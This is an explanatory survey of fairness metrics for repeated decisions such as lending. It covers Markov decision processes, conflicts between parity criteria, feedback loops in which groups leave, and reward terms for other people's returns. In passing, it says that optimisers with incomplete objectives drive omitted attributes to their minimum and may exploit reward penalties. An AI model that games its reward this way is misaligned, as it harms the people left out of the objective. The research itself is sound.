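# Fairness metrics for sequential decisions and the difficulty of specifying them

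## Sequential decisions, groups and the basic fairness criteria

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a decision system treats different people or groups. Researchers devised most of the well-known metrics for single decisions, such as one batch of loan applications, one intake of students, or one risk score per defendant. But many systems make repeated decisions about the same population, and each decision alters the conditions for the next. An applicant whom a bank refuses this year may come back poorer or not at all. Researchers who study fairness in sequential decisions try to work out what to compare between groups, and over what period, when decisions have such after-effects. They have proposed several rival metrics, which often lead to different policies.

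Consumer lending is the usual test case, partly because US regulations already cover credit scoring and banking practices, as *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) points out. Suppose a bank lends every month to the residents of one town. Some residents apply, the bank approves or refuses each application, and borrowers repay or default. The residents belong to two groups, red and blue. Blue residents are richer on average and repay more often.

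### Lending as a Markov decision process

The standard model for such a situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The *state* s describes the situation at one time step, which here means the applicants' credit scores, wealth and group. The *action* a is the bank's choice to approve or refuse. The *transition* function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ next month. The *reward* R(s, a) is the immediate payoff, here the bank's profit. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), a lending simulator, sets the reward to the interest when a borrower repays, a loss of the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and zero when the bank refuses. With 25 per cent interest and loans of equal size, the bank breaks even when 80 per cent of its borrowers repay.

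The *agent* is the system that picks the actions, whether someone programmed its rules or it learned them. The model is named after the Markov property. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) explains that under this property, the outcome of an action depends only on the current state, not on the agent's earlier states and actions. A loan that a resident repaid two years ago affects the outcome only if the current state reflects it.

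A *policy* π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Under a given policy the bank collects a stream of rewards. Their sum, with later rewards weighted less, is the *return*, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

η(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ·R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation averages over everything random: who applies first, who repays, and what the policy does if it randomises. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls "how myopic or farsighted the objective is" (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023, *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*). Somebody has to choose γ, and that choice can reverse a decision. Suppose a first loan to a new customer costs the bank 1 unit on average, and every later monthly loan earns 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the later loans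 are worth only 0.5 in total, so the bank does better to refuse. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 4.5, so the bank does better to lend.

If the agent knows the transition and reward functions, it can compute a good policy in advance. If it does not, it can use reinforcement learning, which means trying actions, observing the rewards and adjusting the policy.

The reward in this model is the bank's, so *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) adds a separate quantity for the applicant, for example 1 if the bank offers a loan and 0 if it does not. The bank still maximises its own return, subject to a fairness constraint that compares the applicants' quantity between groups. The *disparity* is the difference between the two groups in the quantity a criterion compares.

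### Criteria for a single round

For a single month in the town, A = 1 if the bank approves an applicant, and Y = 1 if that applicant would repay. Fairness tests of this sort take the population as given and use one snapshot of it. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) call them "static" in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*.

*Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

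P(A = 1 | red) = P(A = 1 | blue)

Anyone can check statistical parity without knowing who would have repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections. First, a bank could choose blue borrowers carefully and red borrowers carelessly and still pass, as long as it lent to the same percentage of each group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, a bank that lent to exactly those who would repay would fail.

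Their alternative is *equality of opportunity*, which looks only at people who would repay:

P(A = 1 | Y = 1, red) = P(A = 1 | Y = 1, blue)

The quantity on each side is the true positive rate (TPR). A stricter version, *equalized odds*, also requires equal false positive rates (FPR), the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves. A bank with perfect foresight, which approves exactly the applicants who would repay, always passes both tests. The drawback is that both tests depend on Y, so they treat each group's present ability to repay as the measure of who deserves a loan, regardless of how that ability came about.

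*Equal predictive value* turns the condition round and starts from the people whom the bank approved:

P(Y = 1 | A = 1, red) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, blue)

Here each side is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay. A related condition for scores is *calibration*. Among people with a score of 0.7, for example, about 70 per cent in each group should repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, defend calibration by its effect on the people who use the scores. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to different repayment rates for red and blue applicants, a loan officer would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

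*Individual fairness* dispenses with group averages. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, and write it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people x and y. M(x) is the probability distribution over decisions that x faces, D is a distance between two such distributions, and d says how different the two people are for the task at hand. With only two possible decisions, D can simply be the gap between two approval probabilities. If d(x, y) = 0.1 and x has a 70 per cent chance of a loan, then y's chance must lie between 60 and 80 per cent.

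What this condition requires depends on d. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to such a metric is among the hardest parts of their proposal, and suggest a public metric that a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose. They also prove that their condition guarantees nearly equal group rates only if the two groups have nearly the same distribution under d. If d is based on credit scores and most red residents have low ones, a bank can treat every pair of similar people alike and still lend to few red residents.

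### Why the criteria conflict

One might hope to impose all the group criteria together. Arithmetic rules that out in nearly every realistic case. Let p be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who would repay. In a group of N people, pN would repay and the bank approves TPR·pN of them. If a share PPV of all approved applicants repay, the number of mistaken approvals must be TPR·pN·(1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1−p)N people who would default gives the formula in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

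FPR = [p/(1−p)] · [(1−PPV)/PPV] · TPR

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in both groups. If blue residents have a base rate of 0.5, their false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If red residents have a base rate of 0.2, theirs is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Someone who would default is therefore four times as likely to get a loan in the blue group as in the red group. Better prediction does not generally remove this gap, because when PPV and TPR are equal across groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates match, the bank never approves a defaulter, or it never approves a repayer.

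The table shows the bank's options for the red group. Each group has 1,000 people, the true positive rate is 0.8 throughout, and the interest rate is 25 per cent. Profit is in units of one loan.

| | Blue, p = 0.5 | Red, p = 0.2, equal PPV | Red, p = 0.2, equal FPR | Red, p = 0.2, equal approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Approved, would default | 100 | 40 | 160 | 340 |
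| Approval rate | 50% | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% | 20% | 42.5% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| Bank's profit in this round | 0 | 0 | −120 | −300 |

Equality of opportunity holds in every column, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Equalising approval rates costs the bank the most and leaves 340 red residents with loans they cannot repay. None of the static criteria measure whether those loans benefit or harm the people who receive them.

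Chouldechova studied criminal justice, where a "positive" is a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, covering 6,150 defendants, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and equal PPV and TPR, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The observed gap was wider, in part because the tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

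Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores. Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay, and require both averages to be the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so that

(1−p)·x + p·y = p

For each value of p, this is a straight line in x and y. Two different base rates give two different lines, which cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. Calibration and equal average scores are therefore compatible only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. If the conditions hold only approximately, the data must still come close to one of those two cases.

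Demographic parity also usually conflicts with equalized odds. A group's approval rate is p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR, where p is the share of applicants who would repay (the base rate), and TPR and FPR are the shares of repayers and defaulters approved. If TPR and FPR are the same across groups, the approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the bank approves defaulters as readily as repayers. The hypothetical mortgage lender in Bargh and colleagues' paper meets the second condition. Its base rates are 33 per cent for experienced workers and 10 per cent for young ones, and it approves 30 per cent of repayers and 30 per cent of defaulters in both groups. It satisfies both criteria, but its selections are no better than random.

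Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the dispute over fairness criteria to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They generalise the modern results, showing that when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of the three broad conditions behind demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, since some further criterion will fail whenever the groups' data differ at all. This theorem is a good argument against fairness certificates. It gives weaker support to the claim that every system treats someone badly, because it counts every statistical difference between the groups as a possible unfairness, including differences nobody would object to.

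### What time adds

All these results assume fixed base rates, but in repeated lending the bank's own decisions change them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, observe that decisions can steer a population towards states in which the decision-maker has to give up less to be fair. If lending to red residents raises their base rate from 0.2 towards 0.5, the columns of the table become more similar. The base rate can also fall, and enforcing a static criterion in every round may even speed up the fall.

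Models differ in how they assume applicants change. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, a borrower who repays gains wealth, while default and refusal leave it unchanged. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, repayment raises a credit score and default lowers it by the same amount. Wen and colleagues let refusal do harm too, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive loans. They represent a credit record with two numbers, α and β. Repayment adds 1 to α, default adds 1 to β, and refusal adds some amount τ to β. An applicant with α = 6 and β = 4 has an estimated repayment probability of 0.6. If τ = 1, one refusal lowers it to 6/11, or about 0.55, the same drop a default would cause. These assumptions fix in advance whether cautious or generous lending does more harm.

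Decisions also determine what the bank can learn, because it observes repayment only from people to whom it lent. This problem is known as *selective labels*. A group that received few loans has few repayment records, and a system trained on those records may rate its members as risky and refuse them again. Selective labels also make disparity harder to measure. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a bank that checks equality of opportunity only among its borrowers will always find a disparity of zero, since everyone in that sample got a loan.

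Palit and colleagues make each resident's probability of applying depend on past approvals, so a group that is repeatedly refused gradually stops applying. The bank then collects no data on that group. Two policies can treat the remaining applicants identically but change the absent group's wealth differently over time, and the bank's records would not show the difference. *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* (Zhang and Liu, 2020) describes a similar loop in speech recognition. If a product works poorly for non-native speakers and they stop using it, the data for its next version contain less of their speech.

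A metric for repeated decisions must therefore specify things that a single-round metric does not, such as when to measure, whether to count people who have left, and how to weigh an early refusal against a later approval. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) collects definitions that differ even on whether to compare groups, individuals or the actions available to the agent. The five main views are that every decision should meet a parity test, that a worse option should never be preferred to a better one, that groups should end up equal in the long run, that overall welfare matters more than gaps, and that fairness depends on the whole history.

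## How an incomplete objective leads to unequal treatment

The bank in the town maximises its own return, and its reward has no term for what happens to red or blue residents. Such an objective is *incomplete* because it leaves out things that its designers, or the people affected, care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the effect with a robot that has to move a box across a room when a vase of water is in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

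Suppose people value x + w·y, where x measures the stated task, y measures everything else and w is positive. An agent that maximises x alone behaves as if w were 0. If two policies do the task equally well, it has no reason to choose the one with higher y, and it will accept any loss in y for the smallest gain in x. Designers can add a penalty for a specific kind of damage, such as broken vases, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that they could identify and penalise every other kind.

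An agent has a reason to reduce the things its objective omits, not just ignore them, when they compete with its task for the same limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that if the agent's optimisation converges under such competition, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so its optimisation would not have converged. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system reward advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. The total of all four rises at first and then falls as the system shifts users' limited attention towards the two rewarded attributes. The theorem depends on this competition,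 so it does not apply to a vase that stands out of the agent's way.

Designers cannot fix an incomplete objective just by making it longer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to a contract between people. Contracts have gaps because a complete one is impossible or too expensive to write, and because the parties expect to learn relevant facts later. The paper concludes that perfect reward specification is routinely impossible for similar reasons, and that researchers should design systems on the assumption that the reward function will remain incomplete.

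### Costs that fall on people outside the objective

The objective x + w·y does not refer to groups, but it leads to unequal treatment because the harms it omits fall on particular people. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych et al., 2018) gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that has often sent drivers through streets unsuited to heavy traffic. Residents have to live with that traffic, and Waze has no explicit way to collect feedback from those who do not use it. Even a perfectly fair allocation of routes among drivers would not solve the residents' problem. The paper also discusses the phone game Pokémon Go, which placed fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-Black neighbourhoods because of imbalances in the data behind its maps. Its developer tried to correct this but had difficulty.

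Overdorf and colleagues object to treating all such harms as design accidents, since a company may leave a cost out of its objective on purpose. They are right that we can't infer motive from the mechanism, because an agent with w = 0 behaves the same way whether its designers forgot y or chose to ignore it. Unequal outcomes can therefore arise with or without intent.

### Decisions that change later qualifications

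A lender can also widen a gap between groups while applying one rule to everybody. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A lender gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected profit on a loan is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

so lending pays when p is at least 0.8. Repayment raises a borrower's p by 0.01, default lowers it by 0.02, and refusal leaves it unchanged. The lender goes by group averages, which start at 0.82 for group A and 0.78 for group B. When everyone in a group borrows, its expected average in the next round is

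p + 0.01p − 0.02(1 − p) = 1.03p − 0.02

A lender that considers only the current round lends to A, whose average climbs to about 0.87 after ten rounds. It never lends to B, whose average stays at 0.78. The gap between the groups grows from 0.04 to 0.09, although the cut-off is the same for both.

If the lender served B from the start, its results per borrower would be as follows.

| Round | B's average p | Profit in the round | Total so far |
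|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.780 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 4 | 0.791 | −0.047 | −0.296 |
| 6 | 0.798 | −0.010 | −0.335 |
| 7 | 0.802 | +0.010 | −0.325 |
| 10 | 0.815 | +0.073 | −0.170 |
| 12 | 0.824 | +0.118 | +0.042 |

B becomes profitable in the seventh round and has repaid the early losses by the twelfth. A lender therefore does best to serve B from the start if it plans for at least twelve rounds, and never to serve B if it plans for fewer. Discounting has a similar effect. With no end date, lending to B pays only if the discount factor is above about 0.83.

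The patient lender's objective is just as incomplete as the short-sighted lender's. B gains only because its improvement happens to be profitable, and a small change in the assumptions would end that gain. If a default lowered p by 0.04 instead of 0.02, loans would on average reduce p for any group with p below 0.8. Lending to B would then hurt both B and the lender over any time horizon.

*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) finds the same dependence on patience in a model of a scarce opportunity such as higher education. Each person has an ability a between 0 and 1. With the opportunity, a disadvantaged person succeeds with probability σa and an advantaged person with probability σa + τ, where τ is a head start that does not depend on ability. Disadvantaged people who succeed join the advantaged group, and their children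 start there. A planner maximises the number of successes, discounting those in later generations.

A planner that considers only one generation applies the same minimum success probability to both groups. With σ = 0.8 and τ = 0.2, an advantaged applicant of ability 0.5 has a 60 per cent chance of success and ranks above a disadvantaged applicant of ability 0.7, who has a 56 per cent chance. A planner that counts later generations can do better with a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, because each success in that group enlarges the later pool of strong candidates. Heidari and Kleinberg stress that this planner's objective gives no weight to equality itself. A high discount factor, plentiful opportunities and a small head start favour keeping the lower threshold until the disadvantaged group has almost disappeared. In other cases, the planner drops it once the group has shrunk to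 a certain size, and the remaining members again face the same threshold as everyone else.

### Groups that leave

Group B keeps applying however often the lender refuses. Users of a bad service often give up instead. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study services such as speech recognition, whose developers retrain the model each round on data from current users. The expected number of users λ in group k follows

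λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t)·ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here Rₖ is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the model works for it. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. Developers usually minimise the average loss over all current users, so a group's weight in the objective is its share of those users. A shrinking group therefore has less weight when the next model is trained, which drives the feedback loop that Zhang and Liu describe for non-native speakers.

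Two groups that start out equal can still diverge. In one of the paper's examples, half the users sit at −1 and half at +1, and the model must pick a single number θ. Each user's loss is the squared distance from θ, and the fraction of users who stay each round is e^(−loss). At θ = 0 both groups have a loss of 1. If chance raises the left group's share to 51 per cent, the best θ moves to −0.02, which lowers the left group's loss to 0.96 and raises the right group's to 1.04. One round later, the left group's excess over 50 per cent has grown by about a tenth, and it keeps growing. Hashimoto and colleagues show that any disturbance of the even split eventually produces a model that fits only one group. They also simulated a classifier for two groups of 1,000 users each. It began with similar, high accuracy on both, but after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from one group.

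Their remedy changes the objective and needs no group labels. Developers minimise the loss under the reweighting of users that makes it largest, with the reweighting limited according to how small the smallest group might be. In effect, training ignores users whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the rest by the square of the excess. In the simulation, this held accuracy at about 0.8, while ordinary training failed one of the groups after round 300 in most runs.

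Crowdworkers retyped tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, using autocomplete models trained on tweets in both dialects, and rated the system. For African-American English, the new objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Scores for Standard American English fell slightly. The researchers simulated the long-run user numbers from these survey answers, so the experiment measured stated willingness to stay rather than actual departures. They also warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss users it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

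Adding a static fairness criterion does not reliably stop a group from disappearing. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, analyse the same kind of population under several such criteria, including demographic parity. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, once a group's share begins to fall, it keeps falling. The criterion helps only if it equalises whatever makes people stay. Equal approval rates might keep loan applicants in the market if they respond to approval, but equal rates of positive diagnosis would do little to retain people who leave a diagnostic service because it misdiagnoses them.

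### Adding other people's returns to the reward

Since the trouble starts with an omission, one obvious repair is to put the omitted people back. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this for an agent that finishes its task before others use the same environment. The agent receives its ordinary reward r₁ at every step, multiplied by a number α₁. At the final state s′ it receives an additional amount:

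α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′)

Each value function V gives the return that someone else can expect from the state the agent leaves behind. The agent may not know what others need, so it averages over several possible value functions, weighted by their probabilities P(V). The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to others' expected returns, and it ignores either one if the coefficient is zero.

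The conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), published a year later, adds a comparison in a simulated kitchen, where one agent cooks and then another uses the room. The researchers compared the added term with an ordinary reward and with a method, based on earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues, that preserves the agent's own ability to do future tasks. Each cell shows the extra steps for the first cook, then for the next.

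| Scenario | Ordinary reward | Agent's own future tasks | Others' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, cannot cook | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, cannot cook | 1, cannot cook | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 0, cannot cook | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The peanut case has the most bearing on fairness. An agent without allergies that protects only its own options wipes the kitchen down but cleans no further, so the allergic cook can't use it. Other work on side effects has the same limitation. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) prove that an agent that will learn its true objective only later should, until then, balance expected reward against its ability to pursue a range of objectives. This protects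 other people only as far as their needs resemble the agent's possible future goals.

The size of α₂ determines which agent carries the burden. In an experiment that appears only in the 2021 version, two agents each need the same key to build a box, and every step subtracts 1 from an agent's score. If the first agent keeps the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. The scores are then −25 and −33. Above α₂ = 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, and the scores swap to −33 and −25. The total is −58 in both cases, so raising α₂ above 1 changes only which agent has to wait.

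A larger coefficient can make the group as a whole worse off. In the sequential version of this task, Alamdari and colleagues found that a small positive α₂ helped the second agent a great deal and hurt the first only slightly. As they raised α₂ further, the first agent began carrying materials for the second, and their average reward fell.

Maximizing an average can also leave somebody out. In a mail-room experiment, five other agents with access to different rooms may later need a key. When α₂, the weight on their average outcome, is 1, the acting agent leaves the key where two of them can reach it. At α₂ = 5, four can reach it, and all five can reach it only at α₂ = 25. Each additional agent served adds a fifth of α₂ to the reward, so at α₂ = 5 the reward for serving the fifth agent offsets only one extra step, and the detour takes more than one.

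To treat people individually, Alamdari and colleagues give each person i a separate coefficient αᵢ. Their garden experiment has three agents on the way to an exit. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. If the owner's coefficient is 0, the acting agent tramples the garden. If it is 1, the agent walks around the garden. If it is 10, the agent loses 50 by building a fence, and the third agent then has to take the longer path as well, even though its own coefficient has not changed.

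The 2021 paper also gives a worst-off variant, inspired by the maximin rule in welfare economics, which replaces the sum over people with a minimum:

γ·minᵢ [ αᵢ·Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′) ]

The inner sum is person i's expected return, averaged over the value functions that person might have. The published version describes the idea in words but omits the formula, which gives odd results when the coefficients differ. Suppose Ann expects a return of 10 and Ben 20, and the designer gives Ann a coefficient of 3 and Ben 1. The weighted returns are 30 and 20, so the agent works to improve Ben's position, although Ann is worse off and has the larger coefficient. If the returns are negative, as in most of these experiments, a larger coefficient does bring Ann more attention.

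Even with fixed coefficients, the outcome depends on how returns are combined. In another experiment, six agents enter a room one after another to play with a doll. If the first agent maximises the others' average return, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it maximises the worst case, it leaves the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. If its objective penalises harm but gives no credit for help, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would disadvantage one of the six.

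### What the repair leaves unspecified

Alamdari and colleagues state that their techniques "can equally be used to systematize unfair decision making", and the published version keeps a shorter form of this warning. A designer can give one group a high coefficient and another a low one, or set a coefficient so that the agent deliberately makes someone worse off. Although the designer must still choose the coefficients, the method improves on a silent omission by making them explicit, so other people can inspect and dispute them.

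It also does not specify whose value functions belong in the sum. Anyone the designer leaves out gets a weight of zero, like the residents on Waze's routes. People included in the sum can also get unequal weights by accident, because P(V) may represent both uncertainty about what one person needs and the presence of several people. Suppose a designer lists nine value functions for blue residents and one for red residents, all equally likely. Blue residents then get nine times the weight, even if the nine functions only reflect uncertainty about what they want.

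The units of the benefit matter just as much. The short-sighted lender expects to lose 0.1 on a first-round loan to group B. Suppose it adds α times B's benefit to its reward. If every loan counts as a benefit of 1, B gets loans when α is above 0.1. If the benefit is the expected rise in B's repayment probability, which is 0.0034, α has to exceed 29. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales and that suitable coefficients may be hard to find. In most of their experiments, they gave the agent the correct value function, but a bank would have to estimate one from data with selective labels.

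The main formula also does not fit repeated lending well because it adds other people's returns only when the agent finishes, and a bank that lends every month has no final state. If finishing brings a large penalty for harm to others, an agent may gain by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions, mainly that there is no discounting and every step gives a negative reward. For agents that act at the same time, as in the shared-key experiment, Alamdari and colleagues add a share of other people's rewards at each step, which suits a bank better. That version still requires a list of people and a weight for each.

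*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) suggests that designers could choose the weights by giving larger coefficients to subgroups with lower expected returns, or by letting the members of each subgroup vote on a collective value function. Someone still has to define the subgroups and pick the voting rule, and the paper acknowledges that the wider problem remains unresolved. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that another rule for combining values is not enough, and that designers need an account of the social conditions that make such a rule legitimate.

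All these proposals also depend on the system's operator being willing to give other people some weight. A company that profits from setting that weight to zero has a reason to leave it there. Overdorf and colleagues therefore recommend tools that let affected people counter the system's effects from outside. Residents near some Waze routes had already improvised one by reporting road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets so that the app would send drivers elsewhere.

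## The view that every decision should meet a parity test

Adding other people's returns to the reward means that someone has to choose a weight for each of them. A constraint avoids that choice. The bank keeps its own objective, but it may not treat the two groups more differently than a fixed tolerance allows in any round. Valdrighi and colleagues write the disparity in round t as a difference of two averages:

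Δₜ = μₜ(blue) − μₜ(red)

Here μₜ is a group's average benefit in that round. For demographic parity this is the approval rate among all applicants, and for equality of opportunity it is the rate among those who would repay. The constraint is then

|Δₜ| ≤ ω for every t

where ω is the tolerance. If ω = 0.05 and the bank approves 50 per cent of blue applicants in a month, it has to approve between 45 and 55 per cent of red applicants in the same month.

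### Why test every round

Equal average approval rates can hide harm done in particular rounds. Suppose the bank approves 20 per cent of red and 60 per cent of blue applicants for a year, then swaps the rates for the next year. The two-year averages are equal, but a red resident whose shop closed in the first year for lack of a loan is not helped by the higher rate in the second. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, similarly argues that when decisions approach parity too slowly, a large gap on the way there is a real bias and not just a sign of one. The thesis also gives an example of testing too early, in which an employer has seen three candidates from each group and hired one from the first and two from the second. The gap is 1/3, but six decisions are too few to expect parity. A round therefore has to contain enough decisions for its rates to be meaningful.

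Engineers can also enforce such limits while a system runs by using a *shield*, a component that monitors decisions and overrides some of them. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) criticises earlier fairness shields for switching abruptly between full intervention and none. It proposes shields that intervene with some probability and target two ranges of fairness values, one tolerable in the short term and one desired in the long term.

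A per-round test is also easy to audit. To check demographic parity for last month, a regulator needs only the bank's decisions and the applicants' groups. The regulator does not have to predict how a refusal will affect someone's wealth in ten years, on which the lending models described earlier give conflicting predictions. Equality of opportunity is harder to audit because of selective labels.

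### How a learning agent meets the constraint

Unlike the regulator, the bank needs a forecast, because this month's approvals affect who applies next month and therefore how much reward the bank must give up to pass next month's test. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, therefore look for the policy with the highest total reward over an episode of H steps, such as a mortgage season, that satisfies the constraint at every step. Each person has a visible feature x, such as a credit score, and a hidden status y, which indicates whether they would repay. The policy may depend on x and the group but not on y. At least one policy always satisfies the constraint, since the bank can approve everybody.

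The agent does not know at first how people respond to its decisions, so it repeats a cycle:

1. It counts how often each state and action led to each next state, and estimates the transition probabilities from these counts.
2. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of combinations it has rarely tried.
3. It finds the best policy for the estimated model, subject to a tolerance that tightens as data accumulate.
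4. It applies this policy, which must give every applicant at least a small chance of approval, and records the results.

The third step is difficult because the approval rate at step 5 depends on the policy at steps 1 to 4. Deng and colleagues therefore optimise over *occupancy measures* instead of policies. An occupancy measure ρ(x, y, a, h) is the probability that a random member of a group is in state (x, y) at step h and receives decision a. A group's approval rate at step h is the sum of ρ over all x and y with a = 1, so the parity constraint is linear in ρ. Since the bank cannot see y, its approval probability must also be the same for repayers and defaulters with the same x. This condition is quadratic and makes the problem hard to solve exactly, so Deng and colleagues use a commercial solver.

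Deng and colleagues prove that, after enough episodes, the lost reward and the average violation both shrink roughly in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of episodes, so eight times as many episodes would halve them. The guarantee is weaker than the constraint because it covers only the violation averaged over steps. With eight steps, an average gap of 0.01 could mean a gap of 0.08 in one step and none in the others. The method also assumes that the training data include y for everyone, which a lender's data can't do because of selective labels.

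They tested the method on simulated borrowers with five credit-score levels, using score distributions for Black and white Americans and their own assumptions about how scores change. For a given return to the lender, it left smaller approval gaps than a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward. These results do not measure whether the borrowers ended up better off.

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, propose a method for policies that a neural network represents. They object to a penalty in the reward because someone has to justify its weight and the agent may exploit it. They also object to standard constrained learning, which guarantees a low expected violation only if training could go on forever. Their method changes the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action is than the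 policy's average in the same state. Training makes actions with a higher advantage more frequent. The modified advantage is

β₀·(advantage) + β₁·min(0, ω − Δₜ) + β₂·min(0, Δₜ − Δₜ₊₁)

where Δₜ is now the size of the gap, and the last term applies only when Δₜ exceeds ω. Suppose all three coefficients are 1, the tolerance is 0.05 and the current gap is 0.15. An action with an advantage of 0.04 that widens the gap to 0.20 scores 0.04 − 0.10 − 0.05 = −0.11. An action with an advantage of 0 that leaves the gap alone scores −0.10, so training now favours it. The middle term is the same for every action in a given state, which leaves the last term to steer the choice. In simulations of incident monitoring, lending and vaccination, Yu and colleagues report higher utility and smaller violations than earlier strategies achieved. The coefficients still need tuning, however, so the problem of justifying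 a weight has moved rather than gone away.

### The outcome curve

All these methods take for granted that parity in each round is worth having. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that enforcing it can leave the disadvantaged group worse off than no constraint at all. They model one round of lending and its effect on credit scores. An applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x). In their experiment, repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so a borrower's expected change is

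c(x) = 75·ρ(x) − 150·(1 − ρ(x)) = 225·ρ(x) − 150

This is positive if the borrower repays with a probability above 2/3. Refused applicants keep their scores. If π(x) is the share of a group with score x and τ(x) is the probability that the bank approves them, the group's mean score changes by

Σ π(x)·τ(x)·c(x)

As before, the bank gains 1 from a repayment and loses 4 from a default. It stops lending when the repayment probability falls below 0.8, while loans start to hurt borrowers only at a much lower probability. Liu and colleagues assume in general that the bank's cutoff is the higher of the two, because a default costs the bank the whole loan while a repayment earns it only the interest.

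At any approval rate, the bank and the group both do best if the bank approves the applicants with the highest scores first. The *outcome curve* plots the change in the group's mean score against the approval rate under this rule. The table gives an invented example for a red group of 100 people, divided into ten equal bands from most to least reliable.

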